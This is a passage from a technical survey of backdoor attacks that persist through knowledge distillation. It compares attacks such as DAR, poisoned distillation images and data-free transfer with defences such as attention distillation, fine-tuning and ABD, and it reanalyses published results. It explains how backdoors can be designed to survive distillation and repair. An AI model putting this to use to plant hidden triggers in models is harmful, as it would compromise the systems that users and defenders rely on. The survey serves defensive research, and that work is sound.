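and zero otherwise. Here $\phi(x)$ is one part of the image's content, $p$ is the chosen pattern and $d$ is the distance between them. The threshold $t_\rho$ is wide enough for a share $\rho$ of the clean images to satisfy the rule.

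Lee and colleagues built two versions of DAR. Spatial DAR uses a small patch in the bottom right corner of the image, and its rule covers 5% of the training images. Frequency DAR uses the image's low-frequency components, which describe broad areas of light and shade, and its rule covers 3%. The attacker activates either backdoor by replacing that part of a new image with the trigger pattern.

The table lists both backdoors alongside the conventional attacks from Lee and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, here with ResNet-50 teachers and ResNet-18 students. All figures are percentages.

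| Attack | Teacher ACC | Teacher ASR | Student ACC | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.74 | – | 70.50 | – |
| BadNets | 76.46 | 99.11 | 70.97 | 0.11 |
| Refool | 75.65 | 97.73 | 70.45 | 0.80 |
| WaNet | 76.19 | 99.98 | 70.75 | 0.09 |
| Blend | 75.98 | 99.89 | 70.37 | 0.10 |
| Spatial DAR | 73.12 | 99.95 | 68.52 | 96.23 |
| Frequency DAR | 74.62 | 100 | 70.08 | 96.65 |

The backdoors also transferred to students with quite different architectures. In EfficientNetV2-B0, the ASR was 89.89% for Spatial DAR and 84.64% for Frequency DAR. In DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the ASRs were 88.42% and 96.19%, respectively.

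DAR reduces the teacher's accuracy by 3.6 points for the spatial version and 2.1 for the frequency version. We would expect drops of about this size if the backdoor activates on every clean image that satisfies its rule. If 5% of test images satisfy the spatial rule, and the teacher would otherwise classify 76.74% of them correctly, accuracy should fall by about 3.8 points. The same calculation for the frequency version gives 2.3 points. DAR can spread through clean images only because it makes the teacher misclassify some of them, so its false trigger rate can't be close to zero.

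### Testing whether the distillation data carries the backdoor

Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the poisoned teachers and changing only the images used for distillation. Both backdoors survived distillation with images from outside ImageNet, including synthetic ones. The most informative comparison used two 50-class subsets of ImageNet, one with the target class and one without it.

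| Distillation data | Spatial DAR, ASR (%) | Frequency DAR, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 classes, including the target | 94.68 | 99.96 |
| 50 classes, excluding the target | 0.00 | 0.00 |

This is strong evidence that a poisoned teacher can't pass on the backdoor without suitable distillation data. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the loss of the clean images that support the spatial rule. But they also report that images satisfying the rule are spread fairly evenly across classes. Removing one class should therefore leave most of them, and the teacher should still give them the target label.

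A simpler possibility is that the student could no longer learn to output the target class. Its accuracy supports this. With the spatial backdoor, accuracy was 85.64% when the data included the target class and 88.60% when it didn't, almost the same as the 88.72% of a student with no backdoor. If the student had still been assigning clean images to the target class, its accuracy should have been lower. A better control would keep the target class and remove only the images that satisfy the rule.

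The channel analysis gives separate evidence that clean images use the parts of the network that carry DAR. In the DAR teachers, the top eight backdoor channels ranked at the 52nd percentile for the frequency version and the 56th for the spatial version, while no conventional attack's channels ranked above the 22nd. In the DAR students, they ranked at the 57th and 42nd, respectively.

The difference is less clear with only the top four channels. They were at the 28th percentile in Frequency DAR's teacher and the 21st in Blend's. The analysis fits the explanation, but it can't prove that these channels carried the backdoor from teacher to student.

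Correct labels can also weaken the backdoor's transfer, because when a clean image satisfies the rule, its true label differs from the teacher's prediction. In a smaller pair of networks, Lee and colleagues gave the true labels more influence by reducing the share of the loss given to imitation from 70% to 50%. Spatial DAR's ASR fell from 94.83% to 52.51%, while Frequency DAR's fell only from 98.96% to 94.82%. Pang and colleagues' defence would be useful to test against DAR because it uses no labels, so nothing in its training would correct the teacher's predictions on these images.

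### Other defences against support-persistent backdoors

Lee and colleagues gave 1% of the ImageNet training images to the defences that needed data. The table shows ResNet-50's ASR, as a percentage, after each of five defences. SAU trains the network to unlearn adversarial examples. CLP needs no data and removes channels that are unusually sensitive to changes in the input. OTBR merges the network with a pruned version of itself.

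| Defence | BadNets | Blend | Spatial DAR | Frequency DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.7 | 99.9 | 35.2 | 99.8 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.0 | 99.5 | 43.6 | 100 |
| SAU | 99.5 | 65.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| CLP | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| OTBR | 99.3 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 |

Frequency DAR survived all five defences, but so did Blend, which kept a high ASR under every one. CLP completely removed the spatial version of DAR. However, Lee and colleagues tried several pruning thresholds for CLP and reported the best result that kept accuracy acceptable. A defender without the trigger couldn't choose the threshold this way.

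Fine-tuning reduced Frequency DAR's ASR to 3.0% in the smaller ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from 68.17% to 54.7%. Lee and colleagues say this happened because images that satisfy the frequency rule are concentrated in certain classes. The network probably uses some of the same features to recognise those classes, so removing the backdoor also lowers accuracy.

They also tested two methods that reject suspicious images without changing the network. STRIP mixes each image with others and rejects it if the prediction stays unusually confident, while Spectral rejects images with unusual internal representations. STRIP reduced Frequency DAR's effective ASR to 38.4% but left Spatial DAR's at 83.1%, and Spectral stopped almost none of either version's attacks.

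Another test addressed the concern about universal perturbations. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the ASR of a universal perturbation from 82.90% to 0.18%, while the ASR of both DAR backdoors stayed above 99%. This suggests that DAR doesn't work by exploiting fine pixel-level noise, though it would still help to know how a clean network responds to the same changes.

### A clean teacher with poisoned images

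All of these attacks begin with a poisoned teacher. Ma, Mitra and colleagues showed in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the distillation images while the teacher remains clean.

Simply adding a trigger and a false label to those images often doesn't work. If an image shows a deer with a white square in the corner, a clean teacher still classifies it as a deer, and the student learns to ignore the square. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, this kind of poisoning had an ASR near 100% when the student trained only on labels and near zero when it trained only on the teacher's outputs.

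Ma and colleagues instead altered each deer image so that a person would still see a deer but the clean teacher would classify it as a frog, even with the white square added. The student was repeatedly trained on images containing the square with the teacher's output "frog", and learned to associate the two. At test time, adding only the square to ordinary deer images made the student misclassify them, although the teacher still classified them correctly.

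The most effective alterations produced an ASR of 99% to 100% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3% to 4% for students distilled on clean images. Other alterations worked poorly, with an ASR as low as 6%. Ma and colleagues think that in these cases the student learned to recognise the alteration instead of the square, and the alteration was missing at test time.

On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger made students classify 90% to 98% of chihuahuas as Egyptian cats. Students distilled on clean images made the same error on 7% to 39% of chihuahuas with the trigger, so the networks sometimes confused these animals anyway. In one setting, the accuracy of students trained only on the teacher's outputs also fell from 77% on clean data to 51% on poisoned data.

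The main experiments poisoned data equivalent to the whole source class, which is a lot to require of an attacker. But when Ma and colleagues replaced only 10% of the deer images in CIFAR-10 (500 images, or 1% of the training set), the ASR was still about 75%. The attack is most relevant to defenders who collect unlabelled images from the web, because ignoring the labels doesn't help if the teacher produces the attacker's chosen output.

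### How much control the attacker needs

One objection to this case is that it gives the attacker too much control, since Chen and colleagues, Wang and Zhao, and Lee and colleagues all assume that the attacker trains the teacher. That assumption is strong if the defender trained the teacher and worries only about a few poisoned images in the training data. It is reasonable if the teacher came from a public repository, which is the usual setting for distillation defences.

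Some attacks need less control. Liu and colleagues' attacker changes only part of the teacher's training data and doesn't know its architecture. DAR changes only labels, although Lee and colleagues allow the attacker full control. But its rules cover tens of thousands of ImageNet images, and an outsider would find it hard to relabel them all. Ma and colleagues' attacker doesn't control the teacher but must influence the distillation data and know which altered images the teacher will misclassify.

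A more serious limit on attacks that simulate distillation is that the attacker may not know the victim's data. Wang and Zhao criticise earlier work for often assuming that the attacker and victim share a dataset. Their backdoor survived when the two sides had separate halves of CIFAR-10, and also when the victim used CINIC-10. For language models, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) argues that attackers can anticipate which public datasets people will use for distillation. An attacker may therefore need only a good guess about the kind of data rather than the exact examples.

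DAR's attacker makes a weaker assumption, that the chosen pattern will be common in the victim's images, but this isn't always safe. When Lee and colleagues applied common types of corruption to ImageNet images, the share that satisfied the frequency rule ranged from 0.23% with added snow to 32.37% with added fog. With snow, the student would see few images that satisfy the rule, while with fog, the backdoor could activate so often that users would notice.

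Because some clean images falsely activate DAR's backdoor, a defender might be able to detect it without the trigger by counting the teacher's predictions on clean images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of its 1,000 classes. If 5% of the 50,000 images satisfied the spatial rule, the teacher would assign about 2,500 images to the target class instead of about 50. This check would be less useful against Liu and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, where a rule satisfied by 1% of images would raise the target class's share of predictions only from 10% to about 11%.

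Repairing the teacher before distilling it can also help. Wang and Zhao applied attention distillation to their own backdoored ResNet-34, which reduced its ASR from 99.97% to 5.76%. A student distilled from the repaired teacher had an ASR of 3.34%, about the same as a student distilled from a clean teacher. The repair lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87.97% to 70.67%, but the student, which also trained on correct labels, reached 85.73%.

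## Does a fine-tuned teacher remove strong backdoors?

Attention distillation removed Wang and Zhao's backdoor, but they had planted it with very small training steps, and they describe the changes it makes to the network as fragile under fine-tuning and alignment. A strong backdoor, one that mostly survives fine-tuning, is a harder test because the teacher still has it. The defence then works only if the student ends up much cleaner than the teacher.

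Few papers on attention distillation report the teacher's ASR. Most report the ASR after plain fine-tuning, which is a reasonable estimate of the teacher's because both start from the same poisoned network and use the same clean images. The estimate is imperfect because the amount of fine-tuning can differ. Li and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the comparison network until it converged but the teacher for only ten epochs. The ASR after plain fine-tuning also indicates what would happen to the student without the alignment term.

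### Results from four groups

Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, compared the two methods on ResNet-18 with 5% clean data. The table lists their averages next to those of three groups discussed earlier. Each row covers six attacks, and all figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

| Comparison | Network | Dataset | Before | Fine-tuning | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
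| Li and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | CIFAR-10 (Refool on GTSRB) | 99.04 | 37.36 | 7.22 |
| Xia and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | CIFAR-10 | 87.53 | 6.29 | 5.70 |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 97.18 | 21.31 | 11.26 |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | GTSRB | 97.48 | 54.87 | 31.83 |
| Huo and Wolter | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.43 | 13.19 | 11.97 |
| Huo and Wolter | ResNet-18 | GTSRB | 77.82 | 30.51 | 25.06 |

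Huo and Wolter print 35.05% as their GTSRB average for fine-tuning, but the six results behind it average 30.51%.

Attention distillation left a lower average ASR than fine-tuning in every row, and a lower ASR in 28 of the 36 tests. The student is therefore usually cleaner than a fine-tuned network, but the advantage ranges from 30 percentage points in the original paper to less than one in Xia and colleagues' experiments. In Huo and Wolter's CIFAR-10 tests, attention distillation did slightly worse than fine-tuning on four of the six attacks. Its main benefit there was higher accuracy, which averaged 86.90% against 84.39% for fine-tuning.

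Averages also hide the cases that matter most here. Fine-tuning left an ASR above 50% in nine of the 36 tests:

| Comparison | Attack | Dataset | Fine-tuning | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Trojan | CIFAR-10 | 71.76 | 19.63 |
| Li and colleagues | CL | CIFAR-10 | 75.08 | 9.18 |
| Pang and colleagues | CL | CIFAR-10 | 97.14 | 52.74 |
| Pang and colleagues | BadNets | GTSRB | 99.99 | 9.22 |
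| Pang and colleagues | IAB | GTSRB | 58.91 | 46.94 |
| Pang and colleagues | CL | GTSRB | 67.68 | 37.82 |
| Pang and colleagues | SIG | GTSRB | 96.59 | 96.64 |
| Huo and Wolter | CL | CIFAR-10 | 54.37 | 44.86 |
| Huo and Wolter | BPP | GTSRB | 67.06 | 63.85 |

BPP reduces the number of colours in an image so slightly that people rarely notice. Attention distillation brought the ASR below 10% for only two of these nine backdoors, and six still had an ASR above 37%. It mostly succeeds where fine-tuning alone would have been nearly enough. In the 17 tests where fine-tuning had already brought the ASR below 10%, the ASR after attention distillation was below 6% in all but one.

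BadNets on GTSRB is the clearest exception. Fine-tuning had no effect on that backdoor on average across 14 poisoned networks, but attention distillation almost removed it. If the teachers were like the fine-tuned networks, they responded to the trigger as strongly as the original poisoned networks did, so the students had no weaker response to copy. Disruption of the students' weights during training may therefore explain the result better than imitation of the teachers.

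The CL results suggest that the fine-tuned teacher is the weak point. Pang and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation, which all include a fine-tuning stage, did badly against this attack on CIFAR-10. They suspect that the adversarial noise in CL's poisoned images makes it hard for fine-tuning to reconnect normal images with the target label when clean data is scarce. Adversarial neuron pruning, which doesn't retrain the network, left an ASR of 4.62%, and Huo and Wolter found 4.57% for pruning. This backdoor can therefore be removed, but methods that depend on fine-tuning don't do so reliably.

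The SIG result on GTSRB is weaker evidence against fine-tuned teachers in particular, because even the best method that used labels left an ASR of 30.54%. Pang and colleagues had made the stripes strong enough to see easily.

Huo and Wolter also measured how often the repaired networks classified triggered images correctly. After attention distillation, Refool's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 4.24%, but the network correctly classified 41.53% of the images with a reflection, compared with 81.01% of clean images. Some of that gap must come from the reflections obscuring the objects. Still, a low ASR means only that triggered images rarely get the attacker's chosen label, and the trigger may continue to cause other errors.

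### Why fine-tuning results vary so much

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture as Li and colleagues, with the same share of clean data, batch size, starting learning rate and image preprocessing. Yet fine-tuning left an average ASR of 37.36% in one paper and 6.29% in the other.

About 16 of the 31 points between the averages come from two attacks that were weaker in Xia and colleagues' experiments. Before any repair, their CL attack had an ASR of 45.94% and their Blend attack 79.42%, while both were above 99% in the original experiments.

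Most of the rest comes from Trojan, which had an ASR of almost 100% in both papers. Fine-tuning reduced it to 71.76% in one and 3.57% in the other. An ASR near 100% is evidently a poor measure of how firmly a network has learned a backdoor, because the network may give the attacker's label with slight or overwhelming confidence. Trojan also computes its trigger from a particular network, so the two groups may have used different triggers.

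The learning rate could also contribute. Li and colleagues divided theirs by ten every two epochs, so most of the disruption had to happen early, and training beyond the tenth epoch could hardly have changed anything. Xia and colleagues report only the starting rate. If theirs stayed high for longer, fine-tuning would have disrupted the backdoor more.

Changing the data augmentation can raise or lower ASR after fine-tuning by tens of points. When Li and colleagues replaced their full set of augmentations with small Cutout patches alone, Refool's ASR rose from 14.38% to 91.86%, but Trojan's fell from 71.76% to 50.22% and Blend's from 36.60% to 15.30%. Pang and colleagues used crops and flips without Cutout, so their fine-tuning results are hard to compare with those of either earlier paper.

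Training for more epochs doesn't reliably help. Pang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and reduced Blend's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 5.20%, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiment it was still 82.22% after 100 epochs.

The best evidence that the poisoned network itself matters comes from Xu and colleagues, who kept the defence settings fixed. On BadNets networks trained with the BackdoorBench toolkit, fine-tuning left an ASR of 1.5% and attention distillation left 1.4%. On networks trained with their own code, fine-tuning left 37% and attention distillation left 48%. The two sets of networks also differed slightly in architecture, and the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images for the toolkit's networks but 5% for the others.

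They then isolated one cause by changing only the learning-rate schedule the attacker used in training. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation cut BadNets' attack success rate to 5% or below in all 33 attempts when the learning rate had declined smoothly towards zero, but in 15 of 33 when it had never fallen. A defender who downloads a network usually cannot know which schedule the attacker used.

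So the 7.22% and the 31.83% in the first table don't measure a fixed property of attention distillation. Comparisons between methods on the same poisoned networks are more trustworthy, and they show a much smaller advantage for attention distillation than the original paper did.

### Larger benchmarks

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 repair methods, including fine-tuning and attention distillation. They combined four architectures, three datasets, eight attacks and three poisoning rates to make 288 poisoned set-ups, and repeated each repair with ten different samples of clean data. For fine-tuning and attention distillation, they used the toolkit's default settings, so they didn't tune $\beta$ to each attack. Most newer methods did not do substantially better overall than two early ones.

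Their defenders had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, that is at most 1,000 images, compared with the 2,500 used for the results in the tables above. These conditions are demanding, since the method's average ASR rose to 35.93% with 500 images in its own paper. Dunnett and colleagues also question how the student could become clean when fine-tuning has failed to clean the teacher. They cite two papers on improved fine-tuning that found ordinary fine-tuning ineffective.

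In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 183 papers evaluated their defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth of the papers used the full ImageNet dataset. Researchers rarely tested clean-label attacks and almost never tested an attacker who knew the defence. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that success on simple datasets often didn't carry over to harder ones.

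Fine-tuning results on ImageNet support this. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, which removed WaNet and BadNets but left Refool at 92.3% and barely affected Blend. Li and colleagues had found Refool fairly easy to weaken on traffic signs, and Pang and colleagues had found the same of Blend on CIFAR-10, so an attack that is weak on one dataset can be strong on another. Fine-tuning also reduced the BadNets network's accuracy from 76.46% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues list attention distillation among their defences but give no scores for it, so their results are evidence only about the quality of the teacher.

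In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, attention distillation barely weakened the backdoor in a vision-language model, and the model lost 3.28 points on a test of questions about images. The method was designed for convolutional networks, so adapting it to a different kind of image encoder may partly explain these results.

### The never-poisoned twin

Removing a backdoor usually lowers a network's accuracy. Papers attribute the drop to the removal, although a defence may lower the accuracy of any network, including one without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues propose running the same defence on a never-poisoned twin, a network trained with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed. They call the twin's drop in accuracy the tare, after the container weight that a shopkeeper subtracts on the scales.

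If $Q$ is clean accuracy, $D$ the defence, $\theta_p$ the poisoned network and $\theta_c$ its twin, the two losses are

$$c_{\mathrm{reported}} = Q(\theta_p) - Q(D(\theta_p)), \qquad c_{\mathrm{tare}} = Q(\theta_c) - Q(D(\theta_c)).$$

Because BackdoorBench doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero, most of the twins were trained on ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues kept a twin only if its ASR was below 5%.

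Attention distillation is one of the eight defences they tested. On BadNets, averaged over 11 pairs of networks, the approximate accuracies were as follows, in percentages:

| Network | Before | After attention distillation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 91.65 | 89.55 | 2.10 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71 | 93.38 | 0.33 |

About a sixth of the reported loss for attention distillation would therefore have occurred without a backdoor. For fine-tuning, the reported loss was 1.01 points and the tare 0.13. Xu and colleagues argue against attributing the remaining 1.77 points for attention distillation entirely to removing the backdoor. The poisoned network started 2.06 points below its twin, and the data aren't enough to determine how much of the final gap comes from that weaker start and how much from the removal.

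Comparison with a never-poisoned twin also exposes false gains. On the toolkit's WaNet networks, attention distillation appeared to improve accuracy, but it also improved the twin by 1.85 points. The toolkit had copied its learning-rate schedule from much longer training runs, and its own training stopped before the first scheduled drop. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning improved these unfinished twins by similar amounts. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the average effect of the three methods on the twin changed from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78.

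A small tare is useful to a defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor, because the defence does little harm if there turns out to be none. But it may also mean that the defence barely changes the network. On Blend, the twin lost 0.36 points under attention distillation and 3.06 under SAU, the adversarial unlearning method. SAU cleared the backdoor in at least half its attempts, whereas attention distillation almost never did.

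### A comparison that would settle the question

The missing measurement is the teacher's ASR when the student's training begins. Researchers could take a shared set of poisoned networks, including some whose backdoors resist fine-tuning, and fine-tune several teachers from each with different learning rates and numbers of epochs. They would then use each teacher to train a student on the same images with the same schedule. They would report the ASRs of teachers and students separately, as Sui and colleagues did for graph encoders.

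Two controls would separate the effects of imitation and disruption. One student would train without the alignment term and with nothing else changed. The other would learn from the never-poisoned twin, which has the right knowledge of the task but no backdoor. The researchers would have to choose $\beta$ from clean accuracy alone, before measuring any ASR, and repeat the experiment with several seeds and both training schedules. They should also try to revive the backdoor, since attackers can reactivate some backdoors in networks with a low measured ASR.

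If alignment can make a student cleaner than its teacher, the student's attack success rate (ASR) should stay low as the teacher's rises, and a student trained without alignment should do clearly worse. If the student's ASR rises with the teacher's, and only the twin's students are clean, a fine-tuned teacher is the wrong choice for strong backdoors. If the student trained without alignment is just as clean as the one trained with it, the training schedule removed the backdoor, not alignment.

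## Can synthetic or unrelated data replace clean data?

Most of the repairs described so far need clean images from the network's original task, and some defenders have none. Privacy law may prevent them from obtaining medical scans, faces or financial records, and a public repository may offer a network without its training data. Researchers developed data-free distillation for such cases, though mostly to compress networks rather than to remove backdoors. The teacher labels images from a generator, or images unrelated to the task, and the student learns from those labels.

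This sounds safe, because nobody has put a trigger in any of the images. Hong and colleagues showed that it often isn't.

### How a generator can rediscover the trigger

Most data-free methods train a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into an image, alongside the student. The two trainings pull in opposite directions:

$$\max_{G}\,\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(G(z))\,\|\,S(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

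Here $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The generator's updates increase the disagreement between the two networks, and the student's updates reduce it. The generator therefore keeps shifting towards images on which the student hasn't yet learned to match the teacher. These images needn't look like photographs.

A poisoned teacher and a clean student disagree strongly about triggered images. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a frog probabilities of 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "aeroplane", while a half-trained student gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.04. Adding the attacker's checkerboard to the corner changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99. The student's stay the same because it has no backdoor, so the divergence rises to about 1.54. A generator rewarded for this divergence gains about forty times as much from the checkerboard as from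 another plain frog. Once it produces a rough version of the trigger, the student trains to match the teacher's "aeroplane" and learns the backdoor.

Hong and colleagues make this argument formally, but it shows only that the search could find the trigger. The teacher and student also disagree on many other images, especially early in training. The danger probably grows later, once the student has learned the ordinary task and the backdoor is one of the few large disagreements left.

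Many methods also use a batch-normalisation loss, which can make the problem worse. Networks with batch normalisation store the mean and variance of each layer's activations during training, and this loss pushes the generator to produce images whose activations match those statistics. If the training set was poisoned, the stored statistics were computed partly from triggered images.

### Ten backdoors with and without clean data

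Hong and colleagues trained ten poisoned WRN-16-2 teachers on CIFAR-10 and distilled each into WRN-16-1 students, which are half as wide, in four ways. The first used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The second used images generated by zero-shot knowledge transfer (ZSKT), which relies mainly on disagreement between teacher and student. The third used images generated by contrastive model inversion (CMI), which adds objectives that make the images more realistic. The fourth used 10,000 patches cut from a single large picture, with parts of one patch pasted into another for variety.

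Distillation with clean images passed on no backdoor at close to its original strength. Each data-free method passed on between three and eight of the ten backdoors with an ASR above 90%. The table compares clean distillation with ZSKT, in percentages. The two "invisible" attacks limit either the number of pixels they change or the overall size of the change.

| Attack | Teacher ASR | Student ASR, clean images | Student ASR, ZSKT | Student ACC, clean images | Student ACC, ZSKT |
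|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 99.9 | 4.3 | 96.9 | 74.6 | 71.9 |
| BadNets, square | 97.8 | 9.1 | 37.8 | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| Trojan, 3×3 | 98.7 | 1.7 | 96.8 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Trojan, 8×8 | 99.6 | 17.8 | 57.2 | 72.6 | 80.5 |
| Trojan, watermark | 100 | 11.1 | 93.9 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Blend | 99.7 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| CL | 94.3 | 2.1 | 17.5 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| SIG | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
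| Invisible, few pixels | 99.6 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Invisible, small change | 100 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 |

Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers spread over the whole image, such as SIG's stripes, are harder to pass on than small patches. This explains only some of the results in the table, because Blend also covers the whole image but reached 74.4%, while one of the two BadNets patches reached only 37.8%.

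Backdoor transfer also depends on the dataset and the teacher's depth. On traffic signs, ZSKT passed on every attack tested, which the paper attributes to the similarity of images within each class. With a deeper, 40-layer teacher, the BadNets grid backdoor transferred at a rate of only 4.6%.

In *DHBE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) found similar variation with another generator-based method. Across a large set of triggers, the students' ASR averaged about 50% and reached 98%, with no obvious pattern. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell in advance whether data-free distillation will remove it.

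### Backdoors that pass through unrelated pictures

The results for the patches are harder to explain because the patches were chosen without using the teacher. The attack success rate in the student was still 100% for the watermark version of Trojan and 99.6% for the BadNets grid.

Hong and colleagues name two causes. "Bad input supply" means that the poisoned teacher steers the generator towards triggered images. "Bad supervision" means that the teacher's outputs carry the backdoor even when the images come from another source. They suspect that unfamiliar images, for which the teacher gives uncertain outputs, sometimes activate the same neurons as the trigger. This is compatible with the argument that distillation can only pass on behaviour within the support of its data, since unrelated images extend that support into regions where the backdoor may respond.

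To test the idea, they trained a simple classifier to tell triggered images from clean ones using only the teacher's logits, then applied it to the patches. It labelled three to four times as many patches "triggered" for the watermark attack, which passed to the student, as for one of the invisible attacks, which didn't. Generated images showed no such pattern. The comparison covers only two attacks. Because the classifier uses only logits, it may also be picking out any image that the teacher confidently assigns to the target class, though those images could themselves teach a student the backdoor.

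Pang and colleagues tested ordinary photographs from other datasets as distillation data for their partly re-initialised student networks. They tried 2,500 images of traffic signs, 2,500 images from Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and a set they call Tiny-ImageNet++, which has 20,000 images from 1,000 classes. The poisoned networks were CIFAR-10 classifiers. All figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent, except those in the last row.

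| Attack | CIFAR-10 images | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.00 | 11.30 | 4.47 | 3.03 |
| Blend | 4.90 | 6.68 | 61.75 | 11.87 |
| IAB | 1.96 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| CL | 1.81 | 3.49 | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| SIG | 0.91 | 0.98 | 14.58 | 17.79 |
| WaNet | 9.86 | 83.89 | 7.62 | 22.60 |
| Average ASR | 3.74 | 17.99 | 15.32 | 9.71 |
| Average ACC | 91.59 | 82.59 | 91.06 | 91.99 |

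Two near-complete failures are not apparent from the averages. Blend kept an ASR of 61.75% with Tiny-ImageNet, and WaNet kept 83.89% with traffic signs. Traffic signs worked well against Blend, however, and Tiny-ImageNet worked well against WaNet, so the result seems to depend on the match between the images and the trigger. Pang and colleagues suggest that the simple circles and triangles of traffic signs set off WaNet's response to warping, and that some photographs from the internet contain faint noise similar to the other triggers.

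More data didn't reliably help either. The ASRs of Blend, SIG and WaNet rose as the number of Tiny-ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet++ images increased from 500 to 5,000. But spreading a fixed total of 2,000 images over more classes tended to lower the ASR.

The weights these students kept from the teacher could explain some of the remaining ASR, but they don't easily explain why more training images made the backdoor stronger. This ambiguity doesn't arise for Hong and colleagues' students, which had a different architecture from the teacher and so couldn't simply keep its weights.

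Hiding the teacher's probabilities from the student doesn't solve the problem. When Pang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's top label for each Tiny-ImageNet picture, Blend's ASR was 69.48%, slightly higher than with full probabilities, and average accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The backdoor evidently doesn't depend on small differences in the probabilities of unlikely classes.

Even very poor synthetic data can transfer a backdoor to the student when the backdoor is tied to common image patterns. After Lee and colleagues distilled students on computer-generated images, the students were only about 15% accurate on ImageNet but had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 94.76%.

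### Images with correct labels

Fine-tuning carries less risk with unfamiliar images because the defender supplies the labels. If a photograph contains something like the trigger, fine-tuning still teaches the network the correct answer, while distillation may teach it the attacker's. However, fine-tuning works only with images that have a correct label in the original task, which rules out traffic signs for a network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes.

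Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared sources of data for seven defences, including fine-tuning and attention distillation. Each defence received a dataset 5% as large as the original training set. For a CIFAR-10 network poisoned with BadNets, fine-tuning gave these results, in percentages:

| Data for fine-tuning | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
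| Held-out CIFAR-10 images | 88.72 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness | 88.23 | 1.57 |
| Synthetic images from generative models | 86.19 | 3.23 |
| Photographs selected from ImageNet | 76.42 | 1.67 |

The main drawback of unfamiliar data here is lower accuracy. Against the Blend attack, images the network hadn't seen removed the backdoor better than clean images from its own training set. Wei and colleagues think unfamiliar images push the weights further from the poisoned solution. However, they found that such data sometimes made the attack success rate vary more across attacks and repeated runs, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

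One remedy, guided input calibration, alters each image slightly so that the poisoned network classifies it correctly with more confidence. The network then responds to the image more as it would to the original training data. With the ImageNet photographs, calibration raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06% and slightly lowered the attack success rate, to 1.14%.

Using a poisoned network as the guide risks reinforcing the backdoor during fine-tuning, because the easiest way to make the network more confident about a target-class image may be to add something like the trigger. Wei and colleagues limit how far any pixel can change and report that the altered images don't look poisoned. The low ASRs suggest that this limit was enough for the attacks they tested.

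### Filtering suspicious inputs

Hong and colleagues' own defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation (ABD), tries to keep trigger-like images away from the student. It uses the fact that a clean image usually activates many channels in a network's deep layers, while a trigger strongly activates only a few. Shuffling the channels ruins most predictions on clean images, but predictions that depend on a few very active channels may survive.

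The defence works as follows:

1. Make three copies of the teacher and shuffle the channels in the last five convolutional layers of each.
2. Give each candidate image to both the teacher and the shuffled copies, and treat the image as suspicious if they predict the same label.
3. With a generator, add a term to its objective that steers it away from suspicious images. With a fixed set of pictures, give the suspicious ones less weight in the student's loss.
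4. If no shuffle works well enough, distil as usual and then make the student unlearn possible triggers near the end of training.

For the unlearning step, the defender searches for a single small perturbation $\delta$ that changes the student's outputs on as many images as possible, then trains the student to ignore it:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x_i\,|\,\theta)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta\,|\,\theta)\big)$$

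Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. The search doesn't use the teacher, the trigger or any labels. If the student has learned a backdoor, its trigger should be one of the perturbations that change the outputs most.

Not every random shuffle separates triggered images from clean ones, and the defender has no triggered images to test it on. Hong and colleagues score each image by the logarithm of the divergence between the shuffled and original outputs, and treat low scores as suspicious. They accept a shuffle only if more than 2% of the surrogate images score at least three standard deviations below the average. Otherwise they try again, up to eight times. In one example, a triggered image scored lower than a clean one 98.4% of the time.

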